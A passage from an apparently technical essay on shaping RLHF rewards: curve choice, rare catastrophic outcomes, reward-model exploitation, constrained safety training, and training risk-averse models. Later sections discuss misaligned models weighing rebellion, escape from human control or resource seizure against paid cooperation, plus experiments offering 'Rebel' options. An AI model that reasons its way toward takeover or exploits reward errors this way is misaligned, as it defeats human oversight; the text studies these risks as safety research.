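Their most useful result for choosing a curve is that the choice hardly matters when the KL penalty is weak enough. As β shrinks, the optimal policy concentrates on the very best responses, and any smooth curve with a positive slope is almost straight over that short range. Two such curves then lead to nearly the same policy if the designer adjusts β for their slopes at the top. With β = 1, for example, 6% of the optimal policy's responses fall in the reference policy's worst tenth under the identity curve and 1% under the logarithm, but with β = 0.1 both figures are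 below 0.01%. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm still did slightly worse than the identity, perhaps because real training stops short of the optimum.

### Matching the curve to the aim

The curve should depend first on which responses most need to change. If poor responses do the most harm, or attackers can try repeatedly, the curve should be steep at low rewards. The log-sigmoid curve suits a reward model whose magnitudes have passed the earlier checks. Otherwise, log C or a negative exponential of C is suitable because it uses only the reward model's ordering of responses.

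A positive exponential suits a system that will generate several responses and keep the best. It puts most of the training pressure on the responses that the reward model ranks highest, so the designer should read some of them before choosing this curve. If they are long or flattering instead of excellent, the curve will make reward hacking worse. The program that picks the final response also has to be accurate, or the extra excellent responses won't be selected.

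If the main concern is that a few extreme scores will dominate training, a bounded curve is enough. The options are C, which ignores the reward model's magnitudes, and the sigmoid, which uses them near the reference value. Neither can score an outcome much lower than the reference policy's usual mistakes, even when the outcome is far worse, so such outcomes need their own penalty.

Candidate curves should be compared at equal KL divergence, because the same β can lead to different divergences when the reward scale changes. Wang and colleagues, for instance, needed a smaller penalty with the transformed reward to move equally far from the reference policy. For two smooth curves of the quantile, the ratio of their slopes at the highest quantile is a reasonable first guess for the ratio of their βs.

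Standard gambles can then show whether the curve fits the designer's preferences. The developer in the medicine example, who would give up a guaranteed ok answer only for at least a 70% chance of a good one, wants the ok answer to lie 70% of the way from bad to good. With the weak reference policy in the first table, it lies at 69% under C, 79% under log C and 99% under −e^(−10C), so the identity curve fits. With the strong reference policy, it lies at 31% under C and 61% under log C, and the developer would need something like −e^(−5.75C) to reach 70%. A curve that fits one prompt may not fit another, so the developer should check several prompts, and check again whenever the reference policy changes.

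## Handling rare and catastrophic outcomes

Standard gambles work well for placing an ok answer between a bad one and a good one, but they are harder to use when one outcome is vastly worse than all the others.

Suppose policy A always gets a reward of 5, while policy B gets 6 in 99% of cases and −10,000 in the other 1%. B wins 99% of comparisons with A and has the higher median reward, but its expected reward is about −94. B would have the higher expected reward only if the disaster were less than a hundredth as bad, and we can't determine that from the order of the three rewards.

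The same thing happens with calibrated rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives 0.1% disasters, 49.9% mediocre responses and 50% good ones, so that their calibrated rewards are 0.0005, 0.2505 and 0.75. A new policy moves 2 percentage points of probability from mediocre to good and 0.9 points from mediocre to disaster. Its average calibrated reward changes by

$$0.02\times 0.4995 \;-\; 0.009\times 0.25 \;\approx\; 0.008$$

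Disasters are now ten times as common, but the win rate over the reference policy has risen from 50% to 50.8%. With β = ¼, the KL penalty offsets only half of this gain. These figures would be the same whether a disaster was a rude reply or a death.

The unrestricted KL-penalised optimum wouldn't increase disasters in exchange for more good answers, because it dominates the reference policy. The danger arises when the network can't learn to produce more good answers without also producing more disasters, for instance if a bolder style leads to both.

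### Why using magnitudes is not enough

A reward model trained on comparisons would probably also give B the higher expected reward. For A to have the higher expected reward, the disaster has to score more than 99 points below A's response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 99 means that people choose A's response over the disaster with odds of about 10⁴³ to 1. Odds of a million to one correspond to a gap of only about 14, which would put the disaster at −9 and give B an expected reward of 5.85, still above A's 5. The training objective therefore has to represent the severity of a disaster in some other way, such as a separate penalty for severity.

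The training method can remove the effect of even a correct reward. Suppose a model answers half the time in a cautious style that always earns 5, and half the time in a bold style that earns B's rewards. A group of eight responses contains four in each style. The table gives the average advantage of the bold responses, with ties in GOPO broken at random.

| Method | No disaster (96% of groups) | One disaster (4% of groups) | Average over all groups |
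|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.95 |
| GOPO | 1.14 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.50 | −1,250 | −49.5 |

GRPO uses reward magnitudes but still encourages the bold style, because it limits negative advantages as well as positive ones. In a group of eight, an advantage can't fall below −√7, or about −2.65. In *GOPO* the lowest advantage is −2. GOPO encourages the bold style even in groups with a disaster, since three top ranks outweigh one bottom rank.

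Skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the right sign, but the disaster's advantage is then about −8,750. Engineers usually clip updates of that size to keep training stable, which restores the cap.

Rarer failures hardly appear in training. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up in 0.08% of groups of eight responses. With 128 groups per step, as in *GOPO*, one would appear about every ten steps. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training methods directly lower a bad response's probability only when they sample it. As training makes failures rarer, fewer are sampled and the model learns less from them. Yet a model that answers a billion queries will produce a one-in-a-million failure about a thousand times.

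### What goes wrong with unlimited rewards

Removing every cap creates a different problem, because a reward model can also hugely overrate a response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward equal to true utility plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their main theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference policy.

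The proof raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(r>t)}$$

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the logarithm of 1/P(reward > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ for large t. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

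Light tails rule this out, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in average reward. If the error is also independent of utility and utility is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of utility.

They also show that a bounded curve helps only if it is applied to rewards before they are averaged. Applying it to the policy's average reward doesn't work, because a policy can still get close to the upper bound with almost no KL divergence.

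### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, on text written by another language model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13.

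More recent measurements of ordinary outputs agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal curve to the top fifth of a 2025 reward model's scores on mathematics questions, and the fit is close in all nine additional cases it examines. (Such measurements are easy to get wrong, as the title of *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns.)

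But training can create heavy tails that ordinary outputs don't have. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find token sequences that a current 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, the policy found rare sequences with extreme scores. The reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell.

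Their other experiment directly tests a monotone transformation. They replaced each reward r with

$$\mathrm{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}$$

for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10, with larger values making the tails heavier. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and had a stronger reward model judge the results. With κ above 1 and a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. GOPO's advantages would have been identical for every κ, so this is good evidence that distorted magnitudes can do harm even when the ranking stays the same.

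Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the optimal policy gives no probability to responses whose reward r is below a threshold t, and multiplies the probability of the others by an amount proportional to r − t. This factor grows linearly with reward, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially.

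### What ranks fix and what they leave

Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, whatever its score. KL-penalised training on the calibrated reward has a similar limit of roughly 1/β when β is small. With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-billion response with an extremely high reward can rise to at most one in 100 million. Training on the raw reward could give it almost all the probability.

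Replacing rewards with ranks limits the size of an error but doesn't correct it. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and outrank all the others. Training on the calibrated reward raises their share to about 10% with β = 0.1 and to 63% with β = 0.01.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) suggests that errors are common among the highest-scoring responses. In its tests of recent reward models, correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. Suppose, for example, that correct and incorrect responses are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. A correct response then outranks an incorrect one 67%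 of the time, but 94% of the responses that score above 4 are incorrect.

### A scale with a ceiling but no floor

An extremely high reward given by mistake does more damage than an extremely low one. In KL-penalised training, a mistaken reward of 10,000 can give one bad response nearly all the probability, while a mistaken reward of −10,000 only removes one acceptable response. This is a good reason to set an upper bound on rewards but no lower bound.

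The log-sigmoid curve has this shape. With a reference value of 5, it gives A's response a utility of −0.7, B's usual response −0.3 and the disaster about −10,000, so A scores much higher than B overall.

The logarithm of the calibrated reward also has no lower bound. In the example with mediocre and good responses, it puts a disaster 6.2 below a mediocre response and a good response 1.1 above one, so the new policy with more disasters scores lower than the reference policy. The negative exponential that suits worst-of-n also scores that policy below the reference policy. But both transformations depend only on how rare disasters are under the reference policy. Making disasters a million times worse wouldn't change their scores, although making them ten times rarer would lower the logarithm of their calibrated reward by 2.3.

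A ceiling on reward is a mistake if the real benefits are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its designer mapped profits to a bounded interval. A ceiling does little harm for most chat responses, since few answers are thousands of times better than a good one.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

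Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

where the best η is the α-quantile. Only rewards below the quantile enter the average, and they count 1/α times as much as in an ordinary expectation.

In the opening example, the worst 5% of B's outcomes consist of 1% disasters and 4% responses with a reward of 6, so B's CVaR is about −1,995. The 5% quantile of B's reward is 6, and it would still be 6 without the disasters. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) recommends CVaR over quantiles for this reason. Unlike a quantile, CVaR depends on the magnitudes of rewards, but only those in the tail.

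*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the reward combined with the KL term. A response can therefore be in the tail because it is bad or because training has made it much more likely.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared such training at different values of α, using a small model with 70 million parameters. On a task that scored responses for harmlessness, training with α = 0.1 gave an average score of 8.5 over the worst 20% of responses, against 5.6 for training with α = 0.9. It was also slightly ahead over the worst 80%. On film reviews scored for positive sentiment, training with α = 0.1 again did better over the worst 20%, by 0.66 to 0.29, but did worse over the worst 80%, by 0.79 to 0.89. (The review scores varied a lot between runs.)

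The smallest α in these experiments was 0.1, which covers the worst tenth of responses and is far too broad to isolate catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would make up only a thousandth of that tenth. Setting α to 0.0001 would focus training on such failures, but it would then take about 10,000 samples per prompt to get, on average, one from the tail.

### A separate limit on harm

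Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where c is the harm score, or cost, and τ is the limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training maximises r − λ(c − τ) and adjusts λ as it goes. Once λ has settled, this is equivalent to training on the single reward r − λc. The advantage is that the designer chooses how much harm to allow, and training finds the price λ that achieves it.

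If a disaster costs 1 and anything else costs 0, then τ is the permitted rate of disasters, and the constraint can be written without specifying how bad a disaster is. The designer still has to consider severity when choosing τ. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and r measures only helpfulness. A policy that behaves like B a tenth of the time and like A otherwise just meets the limit and is more helpful than A. If a disaster's true reward is −10,000, this policy's true expected reward is about −5, compared with 5 for A.

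Another weakness of learned costs is that very safe responses can offset harmful ones, as Liu and colleagues warn. This can happen in Safe RLHF because its cost model, which is trained on comparisons, can assign negative costs. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the limit on average cost as a relaxation of the real aim, which is to limit the cost of the outputs themselves.

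*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing whole cost distributions. The new policy should be less likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost threshold. This is first-order stochastic dominance applied to harm, so it requires only that the cost model rank harms correctly.

The constraint the paper uses in practice provides less of that protection. It adds up the cost reductions at every quantile of the distribution, ignores the increases, and requires the total to reach a minimum. A policy could therefore satisfy it by making ordinary responses much safer, even if the worst ones became more harmful. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if the cost increases disappear, which, according to the paper, typically happens as training proceeds.

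In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the starting model gave safe responses to 55% of prompts, Safe RLHF to 93%, and the version of the proposed method that concentrates on the highest costs to 97%. The cost model that had guided training also judged these responses. The proposed version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in the tail. On unfamiliar harmful prompts with an independent judge, it won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

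Other successors to Safe RLHF change when or how a developer checks the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical safety test after training. Such a test needs a lot of data when disasters are rare, because 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 responses without a disaster. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to satisfy the limits, which matters if the model acts on the world while it learns.

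### Giving safety absolute priority

A designer may feel that no improvement in ordinary answers could justify any additional risk of a catastrophe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such priorities from axioms. Its objectives are lexicographic, meaning they rank policies by the first priority and use the second only to break ties.

Preferences violate the continuity axiom if they rank a guaranteed mediocre response above every gamble between a good response and a disaster, however small the chance of disaster. No single real-valued utility function can represent such preferences.

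Taken literally, the rule would make a language model useless. Helpfulness would matter only when two policies had exactly the same chance of disaster, which almost never happens because a language model normally gives every possible response some probability. The best policy would be the one with the lowest chance of disaster, which might refuse almost everything. Treating all chances below some threshold as equal solves this, but it turns the priority back into a limit like the one in Safe RLHF.

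*SPA* (2025) trains language models to put harmlessness strictly ahead of helpfulness by building pairs of responses and training on them with DPO or a similar method. This only approximates an absolute priority because training averages over pairs. A network that can't fit all of them may get a few safety pairs wrong in exchange for many improvements in helpfulness.

Developers can also express priorities in words. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Developers can write such a rule without putting a number on the harm or the benefit. If the rule limits only the model's own actions, the model can usually obey it by declining, without minimising every tiny probability of disaster in the world. But the trained model may still break a written rule, so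 developers have to look for violations.

### Searching for rare failures

None of these objectives helps much if training never encounters the failures. The method of Zhao and colleagues, called RePULSe, trains a second model to find them. That model learns to sample from

$$\sigma(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-b\,r(x,y)}$$

where b is a positive constant. This favours responses that have low rewards but that the policy π is still fairly likely to give. Training then lowers their probability under π, alongside ordinary training on the reward. Because the probabilities in σ always sum to one, this extra pressure doesn't fade as failures become rarer.

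Zhao and colleagues first tried this on two-token completions, for which they could calculate the chance of a swear word almost exactly. Ordinary training lowered that chance quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept lowering it with almost the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, and counted very low reward scores as failures. For a given average performance, RePULSe generally produced fewer failures than ordinary training or training with a reward curve that punished low scores more. It did so with only half as many policy updates, to offset the compute used by the second model. When the KL penalty was weaker and training was further from finished, RePULSe fell behind methods that made twice as many updates. They leave open whether it will work on frontier models, which may fail too rarely for the second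 model to learn from. They also warn that the second model could be dangerous if stolen, because it is trained to produce harmful text.

The search can use either the magnitudes of rewards or only their ranks. The formula for σ uses magnitudes, but Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling any response with a reward below a threshold, which requires only an ordering. The threshold method did worse in limited tests. They suspect this is because the exponential gives the second model a signal even when none of its samples fall below the threshold.

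A designer can combine this kind of search with ranks by keeping the calibrated reward for ordinary quality and subtracting a penalty for each disaster. In the example with mediocre and good responses, a penalty above 0.86 makes the tenfold rise in disasters unattractive. If one disaster does enough harm to cancel the benefit of improving 1,000 responses from mediocre to good, the penalty should be about 500. With GRPO or GOPO, the designer has to subtract the penalty after computing the advantages, or the cap will remove most of it.

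Searching for failures also makes such a large penalty easier to use. If disasters truly occur once in 10,000 samples but make up half of the search model's samples, each sampled disaster needs only 1/5,000 of the penalty, or 0.1, to produce the same average update. The search model must then produce the different kinds of disaster in about the same proportions as the policy would.

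## Training a model's own attitude to risk

Language models increasingly make decisions with uncertain results, such as how to spend a budget. Their choices show an attitude to risk. Applying a curve to the reward during training doesn't necessarily give the model the attitude that the curve implies.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write recipes by maximising the average of the worst tenth of its rewards (the conditional value at risk). The model will write fewer bad recipes, but this training doesn't determine whether it would later choose $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* reports better responses to the hardest prompts, but that isn't evidence about how the model would gamble either.

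A model can also learn caution without any curve. A developer could offer it the same choice in training and give a reward of 1 for taking the $40 and 0 for gambling. A curve could only rescale these two rewards, yet the model would learn to avoid the gamble.

The shape of the reward transformation is most likely to match the model's own attitude to risk when the reward is the thing at risk. If a trading model's reward is its profit, training on the square root of profit favours safer trades. Even then, the model may have learned only which trades to avoid, and could still gamble in other settings.

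Models can also acquire an attitude to risk that nobody chose. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more averse to risk. A 10% higher ethics score went with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk, and prompting didn't remove the effect. A developer who ignores attitude to risk may therefore end up with a cautious model. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, propose a way to measure and change models' attitudes to risk with tools from behavioural economics and finance.

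### Making extra resources worth less

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training models to treat resources, such as money and computing power, as having diminishing value. They recommend the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where w is the model's wealth, including the present value of future payments, and α is a positive constant. This is a monotone transformation of wealth, so it leaves every ranking of certain amounts unchanged, but it changes choices between gambles. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $40 has a utility of 0.33, and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.32. The model takes the $40 although the gamble pays $50 on average. The function has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with an Arrow–Pratt measure of α.

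The purpose of this training is to let developers secure the cooperation of a misaligned model, meaning one with goals they didn't intend, by promising it relatively few resources. Such a model might rebel by trying to escape human control and seize resources. If it values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of succeeding, developers would have to promise it more than half of everything it could seize.

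CARA changes this calculation. Suppose a successful rebellion brings the model W dollars and a failed one leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a promised payment of x dollars with a probability of 51%, and otherwise nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\,\big(1-e^{-0.01x}\big) \;>\; 0.5\,\big(1-e^{-0.01W}\big)$$

The right-hand side never exceeds 0.5, however large W is, so the inequality holds whenever e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51. This is true when x is above 100·ln 51, or about $393.20, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. If the model discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. For a risk-neutral model with the same beliefs, the payment would have to be 98% of W.

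In general, if the model expects payment with probability p and success with probability q, the payment must exceed

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$$

Raising p from 51% to 90% lowers the payment needed from $394 to $82. But if p is no higher than q, no payment is certain to be enough, because the prize for rebelling could always be larger.

α can vary widely. With α = 0.000001, a model is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and its cooperation costs about $3.9 million, which could still be a good price for the work of a very capable system. A very high α can make the model prefer a small, likely gain from theft to a larger, less likely payment for cooperating. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α = 0.1 it steals, because $10 gives it most of the utility it could ever have.

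### Why this curve and not another

One reason is that the function has an upper limit. With a utility function that has no upper limit, such as the logarithm, a large enough prize could make rebellion worthwhile however small the chance of success.

CARA is also the only kind of risk aversion that doesn't depend on how rich the model already is. Adding a fixed amount b to every outcome gives

$$u(w+b) = \big(1-e^{-\alpha b}\big) + e^{-\alpha b}\,u(w)$$

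This is a positive affine transformation of u(w), so it leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. A model therefore doesn't become more willing to rebel as it earns money. Developers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing how much wealth the model believes it has.

A clever model might still reason that it should not prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit the preference seems unwise, but see no obvious argument that would make a model abandon it. CARA satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory. It also withstands a common argument that risk aversion makes no sense over many repetitions, because a CARA agent that declines each of several independent gambles also declines the whole set.

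However, the function has no lower limit. With α = 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain can add more than 1. The model would therefore turn down near-certain unlimited wealth to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might refuse very beneficial instructions because they slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and advise developers not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation. They think CARA better suits models that follow instructions within limits.

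### Training with real payments

The most direct proposed training method is to offer the model gambles over real resources and reward it for choosing the one with the highest expected utility under the target function. The developer then runs the chosen gamble and lets the model spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

Their other new method keeps the rewards of ordinary training and pays the model according to its total reward. The developer chooses the payments so that the utility of the model's wealth rises linearly with total reward. For example, with α = 0.01 and a utility gain of 0.4 per unit of reward, total rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would earn $0, $51 and $161. In ordinary training, a certain reward of 1 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 2. In money, this makes a certain $51 equivalent to a gamble worth $80 on average. A model that maximises expected reward therefore also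 treats its payments as CARA requires.

This method needs at least three possible totals, because with two there are only two payments, and any agent would maximise the chance of the larger one. More fundamentally, a model that ignored the payments and pursued only the reward would make the same choices in training, so good training results can't show that the model has learned to value money in the intended way.

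### Objections and replies

The proposal offers little protection against a model that is nearly certain it could take over. Thornley and MacAskill reply that less powerful models will come first, and that developers could pay those models to reveal their misalignment and help align their successors.

Ryan Greenblatt, in the published discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, argues that this caution might be a disadvantage. A risk-neutral model might attempt a takeover while it is still likely to fail, and the attempt would be a much more convincing warning than a model accepting a deal in a laboratory. A cautious model might wait until it was strong enough to succeed. Thornley answers that a model would attempt a takeover only if it had some chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that this is a large risk to run for a warning. Thornley also thinks deals could produce public evidence, because anyone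 with access to a model could give it $100, instruct it to donate the money to a charity, and see whether it did.

Greenblatt still expects a failed takeover to be more persuasive, but on balance would probably choose risk-averse models over risk-neutral ones. Greenblatt also worries that developers may refuse to use a model that openly takes such deals. They might retrain it until it stops, which would select for models with more worrying motives.

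Another commenter doubts that risk-averse models would be useful, since running a company or solving a hard research problem requires taking risks. The reply is that the model would be cautious only with its own resources. Hedge-fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that make them more willing to take risks with the fund's. The same commenter objects that payment can elicit only work that people can evaluate, which is a serious limit for safety research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can evaluate the work. With the probabilities in the earlier example and a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment made five years later would have to be $633 instead of $394.

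Greenblatt thinks generalisation is probably the most important disagreement. Developers can safely train a model only on small gambles, but the choice that matters is whether to seize enormous resources. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* finds the idea better than most, but would be surprised if current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. The reply there is that success is uncertain but likely enough to be worth pursuing. The argument for optimism is that developers can reward risk-averse choices accurately and that the target is broad, since a model that wants paperclips instead of what its developers intended is still safe to bargain with if it is cautious enough about resources. This argument is a reason to run experiments, but it doesn't establish how they will turn out.

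### What a ranking of gambles can teach

Ranking guaranteed amounts of money can't teach a model how risk-averse to be. Models with α = 0.01, α = 0.1 and no risk aversion all rank $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them.

A ranking of gambles, by contrast, can narrow down a CARA agent's risk-aversion coefficient α. If the agent prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, α must be above 0.0082. If it prefers the same gamble to $37 for certain, α must be below 0.0109. Two ordinary preference labels are therefore enough to confine α to a narrow range, without any measure of how strong the preferences are. The standard gamble method also measures utility through choices between a gamble and a certain outcome.

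So the cardinal information about money can come from which gamble the reward ranks higher, rather than from the size of the reward. GOPO ignores reward magnitudes, but it could still teach a model CARA if the reward ranked the model's choices between gambles correctly. An objective that is invariant to monotone transformations of reward is therefore compatible with training any attitude to risk.

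Raters have to compare the gambles themselves, not their results. Suppose raters judge a model's choice between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 after seeing how the coin landed. Those who prefer more money will favour each option half the time, whatever their attitude to risk, and raising the prize to $1 million wouldn't change their labels. Developers who train agents on finished tasks could easily make this mistake, because a rater may see only whether a risky decision succeeded.

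### From small gambles to enormous ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, using CARA with α = 0.01 as the target. They then offered it a choice between a safer "Cooperate" option and a "Rebel" option with a lower chance of a vastly larger prize. The stakes in training and testing differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude.

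Before training, the model cooperated in about 2% of the choices with astronomical stakes. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked answers, raised this to about 70%. DPO on pairs of answers reached 52%. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs, reached 39%. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had already studied using such vectors to change attitudes to risk, in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues report in their paper's workshop abstract that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama.

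The DPO result shows that a model can learn an attitude to risk from preference pairs over gambles. Each pair ranked the best answer under CARA above the one with the highest expected value. DPO scored lower than supervised fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that models learn less from pairs than from worked answers, because DPO used only 600 pairs and supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 examples.

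In a variant called tie training, some of the worked questions had two or three equally good options. A tie shows exactly where the model should be indifferent, which should help determine α, but this method also scored about 70%. A reward model trained to recognise the right degree of caution picked the better answer 99.6% of the time, although judging an answer is easier than producing one.

These are large changes, but the researchers' own summary, *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, stresses that the best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time. A model picking at random between two options would cooperate half the time, so 52% cooperation isn't a settled preference. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model that describes a cautious choice may not make one when real resources are available.

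The caution partly carried over to computing time, human lives and users' money. The carryover to users' money is a mixed result, since the proposal asks for caution only with the model's own resources. If a client wants the highest expected return, a model that is as cautious with the client's savings as with its own resources would serve them badly.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the attitude instead of demonstrating it. They wrote twelve versions of a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula. A frozen copy of the model read the constitution and acted as the teacher. The student responded to open-ended situations without seeing the constitution, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's. The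 training situations excluded two-option menus with numerical probabilities, which resemble the benchmark used by Zhang and colleagues.

The experiment covered two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers compared the students with models trained directly on the benchmark's small gambles. They then changed the format of the questions, for instance by describing probabilities in words, hiding the decision inside a larger task, or requiring the model to act through a software tool.

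On these altered questions, the best students on the two Qwen models made the choice CARA recommends 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the models trained on the benchmark. On Gemma, the benchmark-trained models did as well as the students or better. The Qwen figures are for the best of twelve constitutions, so a developer who wrote only one might do worse. On the usual menu questions, the average Qwen student also learned much less from its teacher than the average Gemma student did.

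Some of the benchmark-trained models apparently learned the format as well as the attitude to risk. When the researchers replaced the menu with a free allocation of money, these models often replied in the style of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble. This is a reason to train and test on varied tasks, whichever method a developer uses.

The largest Gemma student had the opposite fault. On gambles where an agent with α = 0.01 would be nearly indifferent, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It had learned to avoid risk, but not to the right degree. Dhoot and colleagues also found that statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures on all four models, and that adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

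General knowledge scores barely changed. But all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could undermine the plan to pay for research years later. At a discount rate of 50% a year instead of 10%, the payment would have to rise from $633 to nearly $3,000. The evidence for this preference is questionnaire answers, which may not predict how a model would value a real deferred payment. Other side effects, such as changes in power-seeking, were small or inconsistent.

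### Whose attitude to risk to adopt

When a model acts for someone, the developer has to decide whether it should share that person's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner. Both value an exciting restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both expect a 50% chance of getting a table at the exciting one. Nate tries the exciting restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their values and beliefs couldn't choose correctly for both.

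Harsanyi would deny that two people with the same strength of preference should choose differently. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead treat attitude to risk as a separate fact about a person, and point out that people often violate expected utility theory anyway. In a famous example by Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function for money fits both choices, because the first requires

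$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0)$$

and the second requires the reverse. A developer who wanted a model to reproduce these choices couldn't do it by averaging any monotone transformation of money.

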